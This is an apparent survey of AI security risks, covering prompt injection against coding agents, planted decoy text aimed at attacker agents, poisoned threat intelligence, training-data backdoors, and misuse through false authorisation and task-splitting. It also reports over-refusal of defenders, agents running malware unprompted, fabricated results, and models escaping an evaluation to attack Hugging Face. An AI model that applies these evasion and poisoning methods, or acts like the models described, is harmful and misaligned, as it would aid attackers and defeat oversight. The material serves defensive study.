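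Agents that review code have the same weakness as those that attack websites. In the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, researchers added a malicious program to a copy of a real open-source library. The documentation described a script as the project's own security check, but the script launched the malicious program. Other files made the program look harmless. The researchers then asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test the library's security, and both ran the program without asking the user. The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and with GPT-5.5.

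The researchers used modes in which a second model approves commands it considers safe, so the same false story had to deceive that model too. They give no success rate, and the AI Now Institute opposes the rapid adoption of defensive AI, but the demonstration is still useful. Distrust of a library may be the reason someone asks an agent to check it, and in this case the check itself ran the malware.

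### Decoys that take over an attacker's agent

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, used planted text as a defense against attackers' agents a year before the CAI study. Their system, Mantis, adds fake services to a server, such as a file store that lets anyone log in. When an agent breaks into one, the service includes text in its reply that a person wouldn't normally see on the screen. The text tells the agent that it has almost succeeded and gives it a next step.

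In one version of Mantis, that step gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. In the other, the attacker's agent searches an endless set of fake folders for a file that doesn't exist, which wastes the attacker's time and money. The researchers found that encouragement worked better than telling the agent to ignore its instructions, because it matched what the agent was already trying to do.

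Mantis was tested against three agents running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three training machines rated "very easy", with ten runs for each combination. The agents broke into the real service in 134 of 150 runs without Mantis and 11 of 450 runs with it. Mantis trapped the agent or took over its machine in about 95% of the runs in which it was used.

The easy targets made the test harder for Mantis in one respect, because an agent could find the real flaw before it reached the decoy. But the decoys were easy too, and the agents had no warning about traps. Mantis failed most often when an agent couldn't break into the fake login page and moved on to the real flaw. Both models are now old, so the 95% figure may not hold for current agents. Unlike Tracebit's decoys, though, Mantis doesn't depend on a model's safety training.

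The researchers acknowledge that taking over an attacker's machine also raises legal and ethical problems. The machine might belong to an innocent company that the attacker broke into earlier. An attacker can limit the counterattack by running the agent in a strong sandbox, but the endless folders would still waste the attacker's money.

In June 2026 Pasquini and colleagues released a successor to Mantis called BlackSea, which uses the techniques that fooled the 12 penetration-testing tools. Mantis treats anyone who breaks into a decoy as malicious, but a tester working with the owner's permission might also break into one. A company that uses such decoys should therefore tell its testers about them or turn off the counterattack during a test.

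## Poisoned threat intelligence, training data and fine-tuning

An attacker can also plant false information in the material a model uses or was trained on, before the model receives a case to analyze. A false report can then cause repeated errors, and a flaw planted in the model itself can affect everyone who uses it.

### From a public report to a detection rule

Threat intelligence is shared information about attackers and their methods. It includes written reports, such as an account of how a criminal group breaks into networks, and lists of internet addresses or file fingerprints the group has used. Feeds deliver it to security teams automatically, and tools that answer analysts' questions retrieve passages from it. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) describes one such tool, which searches a local store and outside services and records each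 passage's source and date.

An attacker who plans to exploit a new flaw in a file-sharing program could publish a detailed blog post claiming that the default settings make the flaw harmless. The post helps the attacker only if a threat intelligence feed collects it, the model's search retrieves it, the model bases its answer on it, and someone acts on that answer.

An attacker would first have to get false data into a threat intelligence feed. This is plausible, but there seem to be no good figures on how often it happens. *AuthRank* (2025) argues that attackers can easily add false reports and indicators to open feeds. That is less likely to be true of a commercial feed whose analysts check what they publish.

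Concern about machine-written threat reports dates back to at least 2021. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) cites an earlier paper on generating fake threat intelligence with a language model, and *MoRSE* (2024) cites a 2021 paper on combating it with provenance, a record of where information came from. When Wu, Tang and colleagues built a model-based credibility checker in *KGV* (2024), they noted that checking credibility still required experts to read reports by hand.

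Researchers have demonstrated the second step many times outside security. An attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted texts per question, according to *TRIS* (2026). *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) retested the attack and found that a single planted passage could reproduce most of the successes. However, the attacker has to anticipate the question. In a test on code generation, *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) found that attackers who knew users' queries needed only seven vulnerable examples, about 0.075% of the knowledge base. Attackers who didn't know the queries had to poison all of it for a similar effect. Security questions are probably easier to guess than most, because a newly disclosed flaw gets a public identifier that many analysts search for.

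For detection rules, the last step is mostly conjecture, although the tools for it exist. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) presents software that turns prose reports into deployable rules in Sigma, a common format, and uses a second model to check and improve each rule. This check can catch a badly written rule, but not necessarily one that accurately reflects a false report. *ARBITRA* (2026) considers a related attack, in which someone rewords a report so that software no longer recognises the methods it describes. In principle, a false or reworded report could leave a SOC with a rule that misses a real attack, but that possibility is not evidence that it has happened.

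Models also make mistakes when reports have not been poisoned. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) explains that a report about one attack often mentions other groups and methods, which models confuse with the relevant ones. A bad rule is therefore weak evidence of poisoning, and a poisoned rule could be mistaken for an ordinary error.

### One false write-up among thousands

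The third step, belief, has the best evidence from security itself. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested an agent that used 8,651 security write-ups to search for exploitable flaws. They added a false write-up, which typically claimed that some outside software behaved in a way that would make the correct attack fail. Each false write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to write.

The targets included 11 hacking challenges. In the comparison between models, when there was no correct write-up to counter the false one, Claude adopted the false claim in all five of its challenges, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in all nine of theirs. The agents changed their plans as well as their explanations. Some dismissed a real flaw, and others pursued an attack that could not work.

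Park and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 with false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities. It rejected the claims about three well-known ones, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in widely used logging software. The other eight became public after its training data ended, and it accepted the claims about seven of them. The exception was a flaw in the database Redis. Opus 4.6 had enough knowledge of Redis to reject a claim that an earlier model had accepted.

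The researchers attribute this pattern to what the agent can check. It can reject a claim that contradicts the code it can see, and sometimes one that conflicts with what it learned in training. Neither check works on a claim about how unfamiliar outside software behaves when it runs. This fits the code review experiments, where models handled false statements better when they could look up the answer.

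The explanation is less well tested than the neat results suggest, because Park and colleagues assigned the real vulnerabilities to these categories partly by looking at which claims the agent had accepted. One false claim, about the database SQLite, also did not fit into a single category. It fooled all three models when the researchers gave them the write-up, but in a full test the agent rejected it after finding code that contradicted it.

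A prompt telling the agent to separate verified claims from unverified ones cut acceptance from 100% to about zero in five challenges where the agent had source code to fall back on. When the flaw is new and there is no other evidence, the same prompt can make the agent report uncertainty, which is safer than a wrong answer but leaves the question open. None of the agents tried to resolve it by checking the exact software version or testing the claim directly.

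Retrieving several sources helped when some were correct. It won't help if the false post is the only one, and an attacker could publish several that agree. *AuthRank* proposes weighing sources by credibility. In the general tests of *Prevented is Not Protected*, between 35 and 77 out of 100 answers endorsed the planted claim when there was no defence. A trust-based defence reduced this to between 2 and 11, while a prompt-based defence left it between 55 and 76. But the first useful report on a new flaw may come from an unknown researcher's blog, so a SOC that reads only established sources will sometimes learn of an attack late.

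### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) notes that the trigger can be a word, a random string, a writing style or a sentence structure. A backdoored malware detector might catch ordinary malware but label any file containing a certain string as harmless. The string doesn't have to make sense, unlike the cover stories in earlier sections.

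Ordinary testing won't reveal a backdoor if the test data doesn't contain its trigger. On 10,000 malware samples without the trigger, a backdoored detector can score as well as a clean one, and it may even score better than the model it replaces. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) warns of this after experiments with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, usually for a particular job. In those experiments, a fine-tuned model seemed improved but had acquired a significant bias.

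There are two main ways to plant a backdoor. An attacker can slip examples into someone else's training data, or train a backdoored model and offer it for download.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. For a large model, even 0.1% is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, with university co-authors.

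They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The training data ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document paired a trigger with gibberish, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter models. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the models' output became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeable damage, and the increase exceeded 200 in the poisoned models.

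Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

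### What this means for a security model

The result removes one reason to think large models are safe from poisoning, which is that their clean data would outweigh a few hundred bad documents. It does not show that 250 such documents would make a malware or vulnerability detector classify an attacker's code as safe.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach a model. A scanner that produced gibberish or refused to answer would give no usable verdict, and software that holds every file without a valid verdict would stop the attack. A false verdict of "benign" is more dangerous because it looks like a normal result. The language-switching and refusal experiments suggest that models can learn more selective behaviours from a small number of examples, but Souly and colleagues did not test false security verdicts. They leave open whether complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

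A detector's base model also goes through further training before anyone uses it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In the language experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. The figure of 250 includes only documents that reach the training set, so an attacker would probably have to publish more. The attacker then has to wait for the new model and hope a security company chooses it.

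Security models learn from some of the same public material that retrieval systems use. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) trained security models partly on threat reports and blog posts. A model scored 7,916 posts on whether they were in English and whether they concerned threat intelligence, and filtering on those scores left 2,995. Neither score measures whether a post is true. Another model then rewrote the collected documents as paraphrases, lessons, questions and conversations, and graded its own output for factuality and other qualities.

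This process could turn one false post into many training examples. It might also protect against some backdoors, since a meaningless trigger could disappear when a model paraphrases the document. A false claim in ordinary language seems more likely to remain. Both effects are guesses, because Ovadia and colleagues describe their source material as expert-vetted and did not test poisoning.

Defenders are trying to find backdoors without knowing their triggers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) both build on the idea that different backdoors rely on similar mechanisms inside the model. A security team that only rents a model usually can't inspect its internals, so it depends on the provider to inspect them.

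### What security fine-tuning does to resistance

Fine-tuning can weaken a model even when no attacker is involved. CyberLLMInstruct (2025) presents a dataset of 54,928 instructions and answers about subjects such as malware, phishing and password attacks. It reports that seven open models, ranging from 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, became less safe after fine-tuning on the dataset.

*Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) is a follow-up that used a different testing tool on three of the same models and one new one. The table shows how often each model failed the tool's prompt injection tests. The last column is for models fine-tuned on the data after the researchers reworded it to add warnings, legal limits and defensive uses.

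| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.6% | 63.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8% | 71.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 9.5% | 72.0% | 4.2% |

The increases are large and consistent, but they don't mean that a fine-tuned model that reads logs would mislabel 70% of poisoned entries. The test category mixes jailbreaks with injected instructions and encoded requests, and a model can fail on jailbreaks without being worse at resisting injected instructions. Another category, called "data and model poisoning", checks whether the model will produce toxic text or malware, and involves no poisoning.

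The dataset probably explains much of the damage. It includes step-by-step descriptions of attacks, though no working malicious code, so training on it rewards a model for answering requests it might otherwise refuse. The reworded version kept the technical content but reversed the effect, which suggests that the style of the answers matters more than the subject. ElZemity and colleagues do not report testing whether the models trained on reworded data were still good at security work.

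Fraser et al. (2025) point out that fine-tuning can remove safety training even when the examples contain nothing harmful, so the risk isn't limited to security data. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) reports that some harmless-looking examples do far more damage than others, so a developer can't judge a dataset's safety just by reading it.

A separate group, Gungor, Sood and colleagues (2025), partly replicated the result in *AQUA-LLM*. They fine-tuned six small open models on multiple-choice security questions, then used GPT-3.5 to write prompts asking for help with cybercrime. On average, the original models gave a harmful answer 52.25% of the time. After fine-tuning, the average was 76.25% with one set of questions and 84.08% with another. Accuracy on the questions rose from about 70% to over 97%, so a team that measured only accuracy would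 have missed the rise in harmful answers.

They also tested quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Quantisation alone raised the average rate of harmful answers to 77.92%, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 5% to 80%. Models both quantised and fine-tuned averaged 71.58% and 64.58% on the two sets. Gungor and colleagues present the combination as a good balance, but although it produced fewer harmful answers than fine-tuning alone, it produced more than the unmodified models.

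Both studies mainly measure whether a model will help with something harmful. A malware scanner could even benefit from refusing less, because a refusal trigger would be less likely to stop it. To learn whether fine-tuning makes a detector easier to fool, a developer would have to test it on the same false notes and cover stories before and after fine-tuning and compare its verdicts.

### Safer ways to build security models

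Specialised training doesn't always make a model less safe. Ovadia and colleagues added security knowledge to Qwen3 8B in an intermediate training stage, then trained it on a mix of general and security instructions. The model safely handled 75.8% of requests for help with attacks before this training and 89.8% after it. A final stage of general preference training, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model what people prefer, lowered the figure to 85.3%. Average accuracy on security tests rose by 13.1 percentage points over the whole process.

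The safety score was highest before the preference training, so that stage can't explain the improvement. The general instruction data may have helped, or the security material may have been less harmful than CyberLLMInstruct's attack descriptions. Ovadia and colleagues call the safety test preliminary, and it covers misuse but not planted text.

Cisco took a similar approach with its Foundation-Sec models. The developers added security knowledge during pre-training and avoided teaching new facts in the later stages, according to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025). The instruct model passed 95% of tests on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, compared with 62.75% for the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B. Gungor and colleagues got a 75% attack success rate against Foundation-Sec-8B, but they seem to have used the base version, which hadn't been trained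 to follow instructions or to refuse.

The system prompt may account for much of the 95%. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that the later reasoning version passed only 54.25% of the tests without a system prompt, 93% with one adapted from the earlier model, and 98.25% when a separate safety model also checked it. A company that downloads such a model and writes its own prompt could lose most of this protection without noticing.

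Developers may also be able to restore a model's safety after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the internal pattern associated with refusal from the original model into the fine-tuned one. The method targets harmful requests, and there is no obvious reason it would help a model detect a false threat report.

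### Access, cost and persistence

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Known cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report that a tool retrieves | A place to publish that the tool or its feeds search | 30–60 minutes of writing per report | Until someone removes it or better evidence outweighs it |
| Poisoned pre-training data | A way past the developer's data filters | 250 documents in the training set for a simple backdoor | Potentially as long as the model is in use, though later training may weaken it |
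| Poisoned fine-tuning data | The developer's examples, perhaps through a contractor | A small number of examples; the cost of access is unclear | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
| Backdoored model offered for download | A security team willing to use it | The cost of fine-tuning an open model | Until the team replaces it |

False reports are the most practical route for most attackers. They require no access to the model or the company, and an attacker can aim one at a new flaw in the days when little else has been published about it. Poisoned pre-training data could reach far more victims, but the attacker has little control over when it takes effect or whether it works. Attackers have more control if they can poison fine-tuning data or a model that the company downloads. Poisoning fine-tuning data suits an insider or a compromised contractor, while a poisoned model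 depends on a team choosing an unfamiliar model, perhaps because of its high test scores.

Some of these routes are also harder to clean up after than others. A team that discovers a false report can delete it at once, but can remove the answers and detection rules already based on it only if the software recorded their sources. If a team suspects a backdoor, it may have nothing to delete and may have to replace the model without ever learning the trigger.

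## Misuse by people who have access

Attackers can ask a model for help directly, through their own account or a stolen one, instead of planting text for someone else's model to read. The developer then has to distinguish them from defenders who ask for the same help.

Suppose someone asks an agent to test an online shop's login page for SQL injection and show which customer records a visitor could reach. The shop's owner, a tester under contract, and a thief could all make this request in the same words. Whether it is misuse depends on who owns the shop and what the person will do with the answer, and neither can be determined from the request.

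### How far an answer takes an attacker

Because intent is hidden, a developer might instead judge a request by how much the answer would help an attacker. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., 2026) is a benchmark built on this idea, with 430 tasks. Each task has a known flaw and three requests: find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept that demonstrates the known flaw, and write an exploit that uses it to, for example, run code or steal data. The proof of concept is hard to judge because one might only crash a program while another gives an attacker control of it.

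Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that took less work to turn into an attack. The researchers checked the scale by giving proofs of concept to two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and asking them to write exploits. With a level 4 proof of concept, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without one. With a level 3 proof of concept, it succeeded on 17 of 24, compared with 14 without one.

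Any two of the three experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time. In 17.6% of comparisons, one expert's rating counted as safe and the other's as risky under the researchers' cutoff between levels 2 and 3, so no filter could satisfy all three.

Even a perfect rating wouldn't determine who should get the answer, because a hired tester may need a working exploit when a criminal may need only the explanation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing whole topics is too crude, and proposes judging requests on several dimensions so that developers can set limits for each deployment.

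### Four checks on one request

The request to test the shop can face four checks, each with different information.

| Check | What it can observe | What it can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | The conversation and whatever the agent's tools return | Whether the user has permission |
| The provider's filters | The same material, and sometimes the model's internal activity | Whether the user has permission |
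| Account checks | The user's identity, employer and qualifications | What the user will do with the access |
| Later monitoring | Patterns across many requests and accounts | What happens outside the provider's service |

The model has to infer whether the user has permission, often from superficial details. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, tested eight models on attacks against websites in sensitive fields such as healthcare and power. The agents tended to judge a target by the address in the request without checking what was there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused when harmless practice pages carried a real website's address, but never refused in a more realistic test that mixed such pages with content from real websites. An agent examined the target and then refused in only 18 of 800 realistic runs. More careful agents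 would do better, but a real website looks the same whether the user is a hired tester or a criminal.

The provider's filters may stop a request even if the model would comply. According to SC Media, the filter on Anthropic's Fable 5 has two stages. A quick check looks for signs of misuse in the numbers the model computes as it works, and a separate classifier then decides about anything the check flags. When Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed models on this kind of work, 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals came from provider filters, which blocked the request or switched to another model.

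Filters can also act too late. In 12 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace before the refusal. Almost all of GPT-6 Astra's refusals were immediate.

Account checks can show that a user is a professional tester, but not that the owner of the target system hired them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a company's own testing team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is a promise about future tests, which a dishonest applicant could also make.

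Monitoring an account over time can reveal misuse that a single request does not. Testing one login page is ordinary, but it is suspicious if an account tests thirty unrelated shops overnight and then sorts their customers' card numbers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a network, but this was the strongest sign of a high-risk account. The number of attack techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk (0.27).

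Those findings describe Anthropic's risk score, which partly measures how much the model helped, so they don't show which accounts did the most damage. They also leave out everyone Anthropic failed to catch. But they suggest that a provider should look for hands-on work inside a network and at how an account links its steps together, since counting suspicious requests would miss some of the most dangerous users.

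### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that got past the model's training and used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's monitoring detected the operation in mid-September 2025. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributes the campaign to the Chinese state.

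The operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude it was doing defensive testing. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the agents didn't have the context that would have revealed the attack.

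The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection, but some intrusions had already succeeded. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified the victims.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting a flaw, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw and write an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

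Several security experts doubted the account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses that other defenders can look for in their own systems. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "a marketing stunt". *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also objects to the missing indicators. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture".

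The missing evidence matters most for the 80–90% figure, because outsiders would need Anthropic's records to check it. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of attack methods, has an entry for the campaign, but it closely follows Anthropic's account, so it adds little independent support.

The claim that false authorisation worked is more credible because other researchers have had the same result. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which four models attacked a practice target after being told that the work was authorised penetration testing. In a few runs the model refused at first, but it complied after one reminder of the authorisation. The models included GPT-4o mini and a small open-weight model, so current filters may do better.

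### Misuse in 2026

Anthropic has since published more cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It lists indicators of compromise for some of them, which partly answers the earlier criticism.

| Who used Claude | What they used it for | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Phishing, break-ins, and rebuilding malware whenever a security product detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted |
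| Chinese-speaking group, including two university students | Searching for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment | About 50 organisations targeted; more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Finding exposed passwords and keys, and stealing data | One break-in reached the data of about 200 customer organisations |
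| One French-speaking hacktivist | Attacks on European political parties, media and think tanks | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 |

The Russian case is the most worrying for SOCs. A new detection rule normally forces attackers to spend time rebuilding their tools. This group used agents to test its malware against security products and keep changing it until the products no longer recognised it, so each new rule gave defenders less time.

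OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes an earlier case in which suspected Russian-speaking criminals used ChatGPT to help write malware. AI played a much larger role in the later cases, where agents often ran parts of the attack themselves. Guru and colleagues found a similar trend among banned accounts. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of that rise.

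People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of some of the most serious break-ins. The attacks also relied mostly on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't represent typical misuse. A developer also sees only its own service, so a group running an open-weight model on its own hardware would not appear in these reports.

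### When models refuse defenders

A developer could stop more attackers by making a model refuse more requests, but the model would also refuse more legitimate requests from defenders. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

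Most of the refusals were for work that sounds like hacking. The models refused 43.8% of requests to make systems more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but none of the requests about reading logs. All three models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current models.

The problem seems to persist in newer models. Five of the seven closed models in *CyberDualEval* refused every proof of concept and every exploit, including 157 proofs of concept that the experts rated low risk. Depending on the model, they refused between 28% and 62% of all safe requests. GPT-6 Astra did best, refusing only five of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, and its figures imply that it refused about half of these requests.

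Saebo and colleagues scored each model by adding the share of safe requests it accepted to the share of risky ones it refused, then subtracting 1. Astra scored 0.724, but a simple rule that allowed every explanation and refused everything else would have scored 0.733, so Astra's result doesn't show that it could tell safe requests from risky ones. Opus 4.8 did worse than chance on proofs of concept, since it refused 93.0% of the low-risk ones and 75.8% of the high-risk ones.

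Each of the three open-weight models refused at most ten of 1,290 requests and completed 59% to 64% of the risky ones it could be tested on. If a closed model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can therefore turn to a capable open-weight model, though perhaps not the strongest model. Opus 5.5 completed 78.1% of the safe requests it accepted, so denying attackers that model may still hinder them.

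### Does it help to state authorisation?

In Campbell and colleagues' data, models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. People may mention permission mainly when a request sounds dangerous, so this difference doesn't prove that the mention caused the refusals. When the researchers removed the mention from refused requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence of a causal effect, although some of those requests might have succeeded on a second try without any change.

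The refusal rate was 50% for requests that contained both a statement of authorisation and words such as "exploit" or "payload". Judging by the other percentages, that group had only about ten requests.

Saebo and colleagues tested five models on 50 tasks, with the user claiming to be a student, a company's security engineer, a hired penetration tester or someone benchmarking models. These claims hardly changed how three of the models responded. When the user claimed to be a student, Opus 5.5 accepted 37.0% of safe requests, down from 53.4%, and still refused every risky one. The same claim cut GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals of risky requests from 54.5% to 20.8%.

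A user's stated reason for a request can hurt a defender who uses one model and help an attacker who uses another. Neither model has a good basis for its reaction, because anyone can type the same words. Ignoring the stated reason is probably safest unless the provider can verify it some other way.

### Locked out during an attack

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem during a break-in in July 2026. The intruders were the OpenAI models that had escaped from an evaluation, though Hugging Face didn't know that at first. Its team had recorded more than 17,000 of their actions and wanted to use a model to work out what had happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial models blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

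The evidence itself triggered these refusals, without anyone planting text to cause them. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Because the team ran the model on its own hardware, the stolen passwords in the records also stayed within the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

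### Verified access

Anyone can claim to be a security professional, so OpenAI and Anthropic now try to verify who is making the claim. Verified professionals face fewer blocks, but both companies still prohibit some activities. Anthropic's programme, as updated in October 2026, has three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
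| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm must provide evidence such as an industry accreditation. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. Most users must also let Anthropic retain their data, so monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block some permitted work.

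The default approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A company that wants to do security work for customers needs separate approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves, such as a security vendor's chat assistant.

OpenAI's programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. When it began, OpenAI said that verified users still couldn't use its models to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work. According to OpenAI, the programme also covered GPT-5.5 by May, with different levels of access.

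Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's move as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Anthropic started out more restrictive but has moved in the same direction. In June it released Fable 5 to the public with filters on cybersecurity requests and reserved Mythos 5, the version with looser safeguards, for approved groups, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports. Anthropic later let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. All three verification tiers now include Mythos models, and individual researchers can apply.

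Restricting a strong model gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have equal help. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos in the period its 2026 report covers. This is consistent with the restrictions working, though both models were new for much of that period. However, restricting access leaves a private company to decide who gets the best defensive tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this a new centre of power in the industry. New businesses may lose out, since a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can't get Red Team Access from Anthropic until it has been registered for at least a year.

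Verification also can't establish a person's intent. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. A member of the Chinese-speaking group had been an intern at a security company. People like this might pass a check of their professional background. But they would have to give their real names, and a banned user with a verified identity can't return as easily as one with a throwaway account.

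### Removing attack material from training

Account checks and provider filters don't work on a model that people can download and run themselves. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot instead tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%.

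On those figures, the removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Much of hacking is programming and careful reasoning, so a model that gets better at those will probably get better at hacking even if it is trained on less material about it.

Removing a skill from the model doesn't depend on recognising a bad request, so a false claim of authorisation can't bypass it. However, defenders lose the skill as much as attackers do. Someone with the model's files could probably restore some of it through fine-tuning, which can also weaken a model's safeguards. Removal is therefore more useful for making misuse harder than for replacing the other checks.

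### Stolen accounts and insiders

When a system trusts certain accounts, attackers have a reason to steal them. They often look for API keys, password-like strings that let a company's software use a model. Anthropic explains that attackers can sell a stolen key or use it to run AI at the owner's expense, and that it makes their attack look like the owner's activity. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

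Some criminals specifically want access to restricted models. One Russian-speaking attacker planted instructions in an AI vendor's testing system, which then revealed its keys. The attacker then tried similar methods against about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all attempts to reach it failed.

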